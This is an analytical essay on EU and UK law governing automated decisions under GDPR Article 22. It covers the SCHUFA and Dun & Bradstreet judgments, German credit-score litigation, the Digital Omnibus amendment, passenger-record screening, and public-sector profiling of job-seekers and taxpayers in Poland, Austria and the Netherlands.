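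Lazcoz and de Hert observe that most legal writers sided with the Working Party. They name Tosoni, whose 2021 article discusses the right to object to automated decisions, as an exception. District courts in The Hague and Amsterdam also treated paragraph 1 as a prohibition. The Court of Justice settled the point in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that the provision is a prohibition in principle and that people don't have to invoke it individually.

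### The first four years of cases

In May 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum published a survey of court and regulatory decisions on automated decision-making under the GDPR. The Forum's later comparison with the AI Act discusses cases numbered as high as 39. Eight of these concern automated credit checks, and others deal with university admissions, exams, public benefits, gig work and online content moderation.

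Its main finding was that authorities used much more than Article 22 to protect people from automated decisions. They also applied the information and access duties, the conditions for valid consent, and the principle of fairness, which they used to address discrimination. In four cases about Clearview AI, which collected face images from the internet, the central issue was whether the company had any lawful ground for processing the data. The Italian authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo for not checking the accuracy of their automated decisions about riders and of the underlying data, although Article 22(3) does not expressly require such checks.

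Constitutional and human rights law also filled gaps. The Slovak Constitutional Court ruled that the law should provide extra protection when state agencies assess people automatically. It suggested checking the system's error rate, keeping its criteria and databases reliable and non-discriminatory, and informing people that such assessments exist and how they might be affected. The Forum notes that this duty to inform went further than the GDPR's, because it could apply even when a human made the final decision.

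Lazcoz and de Hert describe a 2020 case in which the District Court of The Hague reviewed the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people as possible benefit or tax fraudsters. The court considered it irrelevant whether SyRI met the exact definition of automated decision-making in Article 22 of the GDPR. It examined the legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, took into account that a risk report could significantly affect someone, and found the legislation incompatible with that right.

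These routes appeal to regulators and judges because nobody has to prove that an employee had no influence on the result. A controller must have a lawful ground and accurate data whether or not an employee reviewed it. But a company can correct its data or find a better legal ground and continue to make decisions without human involvement. Published decisions can't show how many organisations complied with Article 22 or how many people never learned that they had a case.

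### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* reports that the Commission proposed wide-ranging amendments to EU data law on 19 November 2025, after a four-week call for evidence. This Digital Omnibus is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Article 14 of the AI Act.

The Commission wanted to replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a list of conditions. A decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. There would still be three exceptions, but the contract exception would be easier to use because it would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

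The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces a recital giving the Commission's reasons for the change. The Commission presented it as a clarification that would increase legal certainty. According to the recital, the fact that a human could also make a decision should not by itself prevent a company from automating it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one.

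The Commission's reading has some basis in the text, because the exception in Article 22(2)(a) already depends on whether the *decision* is necessary for the contract. A lender, for example, must decide whether an applicant can repay. Under this reading, the lender could then choose how to make that decision. The Working Party had also asked whether the *automation* was necessary. The proposed duty to prefer the least intrusive method would not bring back that second test, because it would only require comparing automated methods with one another.

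In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that the proposal would let a company justify automation simply by designing a service that depends on it. An online bank that employs no loan officers could claim that its business model made automated refusals necessary. The objection is persuasive against the contract test but weaker against the new opening words, since "only where" would express a prohibition more clearly than the current "right" does.

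Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns that weaker GDPR safeguards could leave people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, with fewer ways to obtain information and prove a violation. This could happen even though EU law on platform work has its own rules on human oversight and review, which a change to the GDPR would not repeal.

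Member states initially backed away from the amendment. The Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate legislation, examined a compromise text from its Cypriot presidency, dated 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 and of several other changes that would have affected the GDPR's core structure.

The amendment returned in another form three months later, in the presidency's revised text of 21 May. That text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. It also repeated the safeguards and the limit on sensitive data, which the Commission had left in paragraphs that still referred to the exceptions in the old paragraph 2. But it apparently kept the looser contract test, the change that mattered most to lenders and other companies,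 and its recital still allowed a decision to be automated even if a human could make it.

Governments were expected to agree on a position at the end of June. Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from an industry association that welcomed the delay. In the European Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that month. It largely kept the protection for automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

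The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Press coverage concentrated on other parts of the package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, for example, covers personal data, scientific research, cookies and incident reporting but not Article 22. The May draft shows the direction the negotiations had taken by then, but not what the governments finally agreed about the contract test.

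Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October, so it could not yet begin negotiating a final text with the Council. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays an account by the privacy organisation noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members wanted to keep the existing ones, and far-right groups increasingly opposed the proposals. The 2016 text of Article 22 continues to apply until an amendment takes effect.

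### The United Kingdom's relaxation

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive regime. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' test from WP251 into legislation. For decisions that don't involve sensitive data, an organisation can now rely on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data, including its legitimate interests, rather than only on a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. It must inform people about the decision and let them state their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. A British employer can therefore let software reject applicants without first showing that automation is necessary, and the applicants' main protection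 is a review after the rejection.

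## Credit scoring and the SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union case better known as the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong.

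SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, which assigns people to groups with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. It refused to say which of her characteristics it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

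OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she took the case to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. The judges suspected that SCHUFA's view left applicants without protection. They asked the Court of Justice whether an agency already makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender then "draws strongly" on.

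### Why a score can be a decision

The Court answered yes on 7 December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court examined three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court based its broad reading of "decision" on recital 71 and on the wording of Article 22, which covers acts that significantly affect someone even if they have no legal effects. It concluded that the word could include a calculated probability that someone will pay their debts.

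The Court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question already described it as automated. The Court did not spell out that, if the score is itself the decision, a bank employee who reads it afterwards has taken no part in making that decision. The employee's work matters only because it may reduce the score's influence on whether the applicant gets the loan.

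SCHUFA does not itself refuse loans, but the Wiesbaden court had found that banks did so in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. On that finding, the Court held that the score played a "determining role" and affected the applicant at least significantly, which met the third condition.

The Court then rejected the view, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken in 2014, that the score merely helps prepare the bank's decision. Under that view, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one. The Court saw this as a gap in legal protection that would let companies circumvent Article 22.

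This argument is more convincing than the one based on the wording. In ordinary speech a probability is information for a decision, and Bygrave had thought that a decision must bind its maker to some degree. The Court's solution places the duty to explain on the company that has the information. The Court could perhaps have closed the gap by making banks obtain an explanation from the agency instead, but a bank can pass on only what the agency is willing to tell it.

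Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless a contract, consent or a law permits it. The contract exception fits poorly because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA. A law would be a more practical basis, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that Germany had a valid one, because paragraph 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to them. It added that a national law must include safeguards, such as sound statistical methods and human intervention, and cannot fix in advance how to balance the interests of agencies and applicants. German legislators have since been working on a new exception, a proposed paragraph 37a, according to *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, an article on the payments-law blog PayTechLaw.

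### How much reliance is "strong"

The Court set no threshold. "Almost all cases" described the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks, not a required minimum. The Court's two expressions also differ slightly, since a lender can draw strongly on a score that doesn't determine the outcome. The Court also didn't explain whether judges should look at the lender's general practice or the individual refusal, or who has to prove what role the score played.

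German civil courts have disagreed on claims against SCHUFA. PayTechLaw found that regional courts, which hear these cases first, tended to side with applicants, while the higher regional courts wanted evidence about the particular refusal.

| Court | Date | What establishes that the score was decisive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | 29 May 2024 | An abstract risk that it will be | Ban on calculating and forwarding scores automatically |
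| Munich Higher Regional Court | 25 February 2025 | Specific evidence about the refusal | Claimant lost |
| Bamberg Regional Court | 26 March 2025 | Commercial use of the score, supported by letters from banks | Ban on exclusively automated scoring of the claimant; €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth Regional Court | 29 April 2025 | A presumption that SCHUFA can rebut | €3,000 in damages |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | 24 June 2025 | Specific evidence about the refusal | Claimant lost |

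The Bayreuth court reasoned that lenders who process large numbers of applications automatically would hardly ever approve someone with a negative SCHUFA result, except perhaps for large loans where other factors count. The higher courts pointed out that German law also requires lenders to consider income and assets, so judges cannot simply presume that the score decided the outcome. But a duty to consider income doesn't show how much weight a lender gives it, and PayTechLaw notes that this remains contentious for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases.

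The appeal court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) took an even narrower view in a January 2026 notice, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*. It held that Article 22 helps a claimant only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. Creating a score or passing it on was not enough. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, where a bank formally made the loan decision, unless a bank that nearly always follows the score does not count as acting on its own responsibility.

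The burden of proof may decide many of these cases. A refused applicant usually has little more than a rejection letter, while the lender knows how often it lends to people with low scores. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, wants a law stating that credit scores are in principle decisive for any company that uses them. Such a law would spare applicants from having to find evidence, but it would also cover lenders that give the score little weight.

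The judgment also complicates the right to human intervention. If the agency made the decision, the applicant would ask the agency to have a person review it. That person can correct the score but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant still needs the bank to reconsider.

### What a meaningful explanation contains

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her insufficiently creditworthy.

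CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. It then gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision before the Vienna Administrative Court.

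The agency had told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which did not match the assessment behind the operator's refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

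The Court of Justice held that the right of access in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR includes a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively state their view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The ruling gave a binding basis to a right that recital 71 mentions but Article 22(3) omits.

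The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It required that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why its two results differed.

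The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company could, for example, tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then correct a wrong date or argue that she had moved for a better job. But she would not learn whether length of residence is a good predictor of unpaid bills, and the company could still choose which changes to mention.

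A company that relies on trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Companies can no longer decide for themselves to withhold information as secret, but the applicant may have to trust a regulator's check of material she never sees.

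German courts applied these principles unevenly. The Bayreuth judgment, published in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), required SCHUFA to explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding this. A Munich court ruled in April 2025, in a judgment published in the same database, that an agency owed no such explanation where there was no decision under Article 22, and could in any case keep its algorithm secret. According to Ad Hoc News, judges of the Federal Court of Justice signalled at a hearing on 18 June 2026 that they would probably narrow what consumers can demand from SCHUFA.

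### What applicants obtained

In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled against KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, in the most direct application of the SCHUFA judgment so far. A man had complained about the agency and about an energy supplier that decided automatically whether to give him a contract. The authority barred the use of the agency's scores for him in solely automated decisions unless he consented (redacted ruling in noyb, 2025). It also gave the agency four weeks to provide a complete and understandable account of its processing, but refused to impose a ban on the energy supplier.

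Whether the ban applies to the agency depends on how other companies use its scores. To comply, the agency must either know whether its customers treat a score as final or stop supplying scores for people who have not consented.

OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the administrative court ruled in her favour in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* dates the judgment 19 November, while IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, gives 19 December in its summary of the court's press release. OQ had applied to TeamBank for €5,000 in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

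The court found that SCHUFA's general description of its method did not meet the standard from the Austrian case. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must identify the data it used, explain why they help predict payment, and rank them by influence on her score. It must also tell her how changes to the data would alter the result and whether her neighbourhood affected it. It may keep its formula, the exact coefficients and the composition of its comparison groups secret.

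However, the court addressed its order to the Hessian commissioner, the regulator that had rejected OQ's complaint, and not to SCHUFA. It required the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA, but left the choice of measure to the commissioner and allowed an appeal. The ruling came more than seven years after OQ was refused the loan.

SCHUFA had announced a simpler score in April 2025, and the Wiesbaden judges saw no good reason to keep the old one secret. The new score reduces more than 250 possible factors to twelve, each with published points, so that people can calculate it themselves. According to PwC Legal, the factors include the number of credit cards someone holds, the age of the oldest card and the person's own age. This transparency addresses much of the complaint about explanations, but it does not take the score outside Article 22, because a lender can still follow the score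 just as automatically.

A Berlin case shows that a credit check can be unlawful even when Article 22 is not in dispute. A man interested in a solar power system signed a preparatory form in April 2024, and a month later the installer told him it could not offer a contract because of his SCHUFA score. He complained that the company had run the check without his agreement. The Berlin data protection commissioner reprimanded the company, and the Berlin Administrative Court upheld the reprimand on 28 May 2026, as PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* reports.

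The company's privacy notice said it would check customers' credit only after giving them a preliminary plan for the system, but it ran the check earlier, before sending a technician to the house. The court accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in checking customers who would be paying for 20 years or more. But it found that the early check was not necessary for the contract, since the company had previously managed with a later one, and that the company had not told the customer about the interests it was pursuing. It also found that the company should have updated its notice before changing the procedure.

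The installer had a department that applied written guidelines and considered home ownership and technical feasibility as well as the score. Under Article 22, the parties would probably have argued about how much that department contributed. The rules on lawful grounds and transparency made that argument unnecessary, but the remedy was modest. A reprimand has no immediate effect beyond the finding itself, and the company had already corrected its notice.

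German regulators have also fined companies that rejected credit card applications automatically and did not explain the refusals. When such a company runs the software itself, nobody has to work out whether it or a credit agency made the decision.

### Whether lenders can restore a human decision

Critics of the SCHUFA judgment can object that it covers every influential score. Companies buy scores because they are useful, and a useful score influences their decisions. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner saw wider implications on the day of the judgment and compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, the German think tank cep considered that the reasoning could extend to other profiling and possibly to decisions prepared by AI. If so, a ranking of job applicants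 might need consent or a special law even if a recruiter made the final choice.

The Court's ruling covers only scores on which the recipient draws strongly, so a lender can arguably restore a real human decision by relying less on the score. A loan officer could look at the applicant's income, savings and explanation of an old debt, and sometimes lend despite a low score. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 not to reject applicants automatically for a low score, to record how much weight they give the score, and to be able to show an overall assessment in which it plays only a supporting role.

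Article 22 can apply even when a lender lists other factors besides the score. TeamBank argued that the score was only one factor, alongside income and existing debts. The Wiesbaden court still found that Article 22 applied, because the bank requested the score for every application and used a version developed for this type of loan.

The reply is also easier for lenders to act on than for agencies. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land, and whether a score is lawful may depend on which bank receives it. The agency could put conditions in its contracts, but it would have to check whether its customers followed them. For a phone contract worth €10 a month, an individual assessment could easily cost more than the phone company expects to earn. The company would then have to find an exception that applies or rely less heavily on scores.

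The objection therefore overstates the ruling, which does not cover a score that a lender really weighs against other evidence. But the critics are right that it is hard to predict which scores the ruling covers, especially for an agency that cannot see how its customers decide.

For loans, EU consumer law partly avoids this problem. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit gives borrowers a right to human intervention when the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can ask the lender for an explanation, state their point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Member states must apply the rules from 20 November 2026.

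The word "involves" makes this right much easier to use than Article 22, because a borrower doesn't have to prove that the score was decisive or that no employee took part. The request also goes to the lender, which can grant the loan. But the review normally comes after a refusal, so the Directive doesn't require a person to take part in the original decision. The Directive also covers only credit, so someone refused an ordinary phone contract, as CK was, would still have to rely on the GDPR.

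## Government screening of passengers and job-seekers

Lenders use scores to decide whom to refuse, while public authorities often use them to decide whom to examine more closely or how much help to offer, and leave the next step to an official. How the law treats the decision then depends on what the official adds to the score, as it did with the loan officer.

### Airline passenger records

Under a 2016 EU directive on passenger name records (PNR), airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance, to find travellers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law implementing the directive, which led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres*.

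The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to eucrim's *Spotlight CJEU*, a state may not process the data of all passengers on flights within the EU unless it faces a terrorist threat, and it must generally delete passengers' data after six months.

According to European Commission figures cited by the Court, individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five in six of the people the software flagged were false matches. The directive already required a person to review every match before the unit passed it to the police, and the Court spelled out what this review involved.

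Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the screening discriminates. If a traveller's one-way ticket fits a pattern associated with drug couriers, the reviewer needs some basis other than intuition for deciding whether to pass her name on. The unit must also document its processing so that others can verify that it was lawful. The police may not base a decision that seriously affects someone only on the automated result, and where appropriate they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

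The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that criteria that the software rewrites are no longer "pre-determined", as the directive requires. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, an official can't properly review the match and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court.

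These duties are more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't say what a reviewer should look for or write down. They also have a different legal basis, because the Court interpreted the directive in light of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It followed its Opinion 1/15 of July 2017 on a draft agreement to send passenger data to Canada, where it had reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data inevitably produces some errors. A person therefore had to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure against the passenger.

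The Charter ranks above ordinary EU legislation, so legislators could not remove this safeguard simply by amending the directive, whereas they can rewrite much of Article 22. But both rulings concerned mass screening of travellers, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. They don't establish that the Charter requires human review of every automated decision by a public authority.

### Poland's three profiles

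In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the system scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose the profile. Some of the information was demographic, and the rest came from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, notes that the interview questions sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers.

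The profile determined what help someone could apply for. HIIG gives the share of unemployed people in each.

| Profile | Share | Whom it described | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | People considered ready for work | Mainly help with finding a vacancy |
| II | 65% | People considered to need some assistance | The widest choice, including training and work placements |
| III | 33% | People considered far from the labour market | Mainly special programmes, with little access to the ordinary ones |

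The third profile had the harshest consequences. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to receive it. The scheme could therefore reduce support for the people who had most difficulty finding a job. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that it shut many unemployed people out of support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

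Clerks were allowed to change the profile the computer produced, but they reportedly did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Yet in an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The Tribunal agreed in 2018 and the profiling ended in 2019, so the clerks' role did not decide the outcome.

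GISWatch calls this a successful human rights intervention. It ended the scheme for everyone, which an individual complaint about one profile could hardly have done. But parliament could have met the objection by putting the list of data in a statute and keeping the three profiles. The case therefore did not settle whether clerks who almost never changed a result were meaningfully involved in the decision.

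### Austria's employment-chances model

The Austrian public employment service, AMS, began to develop a similar tool in 2016. According to the judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the tool was meant to calculate how likely a job-seeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long AMS had been handling the case.

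The result placed the person in a group with high, medium or low chances. An adviser was then to discuss it with the job-seeker, decide on the right support and record any disagreement about the person's prospects. The conversation could cover motivation, debts, addiction or housing problems, none of which the model used as inputs. AMS planned to make the tool compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

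In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by the time the ban took effect. It argued that the law described AMS's tasks but did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also considered that Article 22 applied. Although internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, the authority did not regard them as binding on AMS, and it could not rule out that some advisers would rely entirely on the score. It pointed out that AMS had shortened its consultations, which made advisers more likely to adopt the result routinely.

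The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It found that the guidelines did bind AMS staff and clearly required them to discuss the score and make the decision themselves. AMS had also issued instructions and held training sessions to stop advisers from accepting the results without question. The court treated the risk that they would do so anyway as a separate matter because, in its view, the case was about whether the planned processing was lawful, not whether AMS did enough to prevent its misuse.

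This distinction makes it much easier to defend a system before it starts. An authority can write a rule that advisers must think for themselves, and a court that looks only at the plan has no reason to examine whether they will have time to do so. The regulator's position also had a weakness, because almost any decision-support tool carries some risk that an employee will follow it blindly. If this risk were enough to trigger Article 22, adding a competent reviewer could never take a system outside the article's scope.

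The Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be a decision. Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the Federal Administrative Court's judgment, and the lower court had to examine the case again. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the dispute centred on whether the tool would significantly influence the advisers' decisions.

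AMS won again in court on 1 September 2025. The court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the tool, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). It did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

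Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but AMS had had to delete all the data in the meantime and the project was "definitively dead", according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The courts ultimately rejected the ban, but it had already prevented the national launch. As a result, nobody found out how often Austrian advisers would have disagreed with the score in everyday use.

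### Selection for inspection in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities use software to pick out tax returns and benefit applications for closer inspection. In March 2024 the government's lawyers advised it on these tools, and the state secretary for taxation then asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether the tools needed new legislation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens replied in October, in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), that authorities could select cases automatically without a specific law, provided that the selection had consequences for people only after meaningful human involvement.

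The authority explained this using the example of income tax returns. Software applies selection rules to every return. One rule might flag people who have just bought their first home, because such buyers often make mistakes. This is profiling, since the rule applies a general assumption to a particular person without checking whether it is true of them. The software also profiles the people it doesn't flag. If it marks 1 per cent of returns as risky, it has given the other 99 per cent a low-risk profile.

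If the software doesn't flag a return, it calculates the tax without human involvement. This is a solely automated decision with legal effects, but Dutch law allows public bodies to make such decisions when they are not based on profiling. The authority considered this condition met because the amount depends on the figures in the return and not on the taxpayer's profile. If the software flags a return, an official examines it and sets the tax. In the authority's view, this decision falls outside Article 22 as long as the official understands how the selection rule works and checks whether the assumption behind the flag is correct in that case.

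Being selected can also affect someone before any tax decision. The authority thought that extra questions, a delay or even a full audit of a small business's books would not normally affect a taxpayer significantly. It thought the effect could be significant if the software selects someone year after year, if the tax office automatically shares their risk label with other authorities, or if they receive an unannounced home visit. If the software alone effectively selects who receives a visit, and the official doesn't know how, the tax office needs a specific law.

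The advice set five conditions for selection without such a law:

- The organisation has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.
- The selection has no other significant effects that occur automatically.
- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when they receive the final decision.

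The Dutch authority drew on the passenger-records judgment to explain the second condition. An organisation can't select people using criteria that nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because someone who suspects discrimination would have no effective way to prove it in court.

### The objection from SCHUFA

Critics thought this advice was too lenient. In SCHUFA the Court of Justice had treated the earlier score as decisive, even though the bank formally made the decision. A Dutch member of parliament asked whether the authority was now interpreting Article 22 less strictly than the Court. The government replied in a March 2025 letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), that the advice applied the judgment without weakening it. SCHUFA had shown that a human decision was not enough if it depended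 mainly on a score, and the authority likewise required the official's involvement to be meaningful.

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt raised two further objections in a Dutch law journal in April 2025. She found the five conditions hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they don't determine whether a decision is based solely on profiling. She also argued that the authority had overlooked the right to respect for private life. The government responded in its answers to questions from the lower house of parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). It conceded that the conditions did not entirely match Article 22, but said the authority had written them for selections outside the prohibition. It agreed that any interference with private life needs a legal basis, and thought that a law giving an authority its public task could provide one.

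The advice can be reconciled with SCHUFA where the official establishes the facts. In SCHUFA, a low credit score led almost directly to a refused loan. When a tax return is flagged, an official checks it against receipts and bank statements, and the tax goes up only if the official finds an error.

This answer is less convincing when the inspection is itself the burden. An official who visits a home because the software recommended it may be following the software as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA. The authority recognised this in its example of the home visit, but its approach requires someone to decide which inspections are serious enough to count, and a small business owner may well not consider a full audit an ordinary inconvenience.

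Parliament had also asked for a list of government algorithms that might be unlawful. In light of the advice, the government said the list no longer seemed necessary, since selection tools that met the authority's conditions fell outside the prohibition. It added that, as far as it knew, authorities used automated selection only to assess whether they needed to act, and that any consequences followed only after meaningful human involvement.

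### The tax administration's hundred tools

The government gave that assurance on 1 July 2025. Five weeks later the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave quite a different picture of one large organisation, the tax administration, in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the administration. The annexes summarised the administration's own answers to questions the authority had sent in March.

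The tax administration was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and didn't know about a few. The authority pointed out that a tool without human involvement isn't necessarily unlawful, since its results may have no significant effects. But the tax administration still had to find out whether those results had such effects, and whether the human involvement it reported for the other tools was meaningful.

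According to the answers, staff had chosen the selection criteria for 40 per cent of the tools from general experience, and fewer than 10 per cent of the tools had criteria based on statistical analysis. For almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded how the criteria were chosen. An official can hardly judge whether a rule's assumption fits a particular taxpayer if the organisation no longer knows why it adopted the rule. The tax administration had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10 per cent of the tools and had tested very few for bias.

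The authority urgently asked the tax administration for a plan by 1 December 2025 to check every tool, make the necessary changes and consider whether any of them needed new legislation. It expected officials to have all relevant data, including anything the taxpayer added, to understand at least in outline how the tool selected cases, and to be able and willing to go against the software. The authority warned that time pressure or a confusing system could turn their work into a formality, in which case the decision might still count as solely automated. It said it would assess the plan in early 2026, publish its assessment and then monitor the work.

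The authority asked for a plan and did not find that any particular tool was illegal. It also reported no figures on how often officials disagreed with a selection, and may not have asked for them. Its inquiry still shows what a regulator can learn without waiting for complaints. A taxpayer who receives a letter with additional questions would have little reason to suspect that the rule behind it had no recorded justification.

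### What an override rate can prove

Polish clerks reportedly changed 0.58 per cent of the computer's results, while the passenger-record units rejected at least five in six. This difference does not necessarily mean that the clerks rubber-stamped profiles and the passenger-record units reviewed their cases properly.

The two rates differ partly because the Polish one covers everyone the system profiled, while the passenger one covers only people the software flagged. Suppose a unit screens a million passengers, the software flags 6,000 and reviewers clear 5,000. The reviewers have rejected five-sixths of the matches but changed only 0.5 per cent of all results, which is close to the Polish figure.

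Even when overrides are counted the same way, a low override rate alone can't show whether the software is usually right or the clerks aren't really checking it. A Polish clerk could also affect the score before the computer calculated it, by helping a job-seeker choose among the 22 possible obstacles, and this would not appear in the statistics as an override.

The job centres' complaints make it less likely that clerks left the profiles unchanged because they considered them accurate. But the complaints don't rule this out, because a centre can find profiling useless without thinking that it puts many people in the wrong group.

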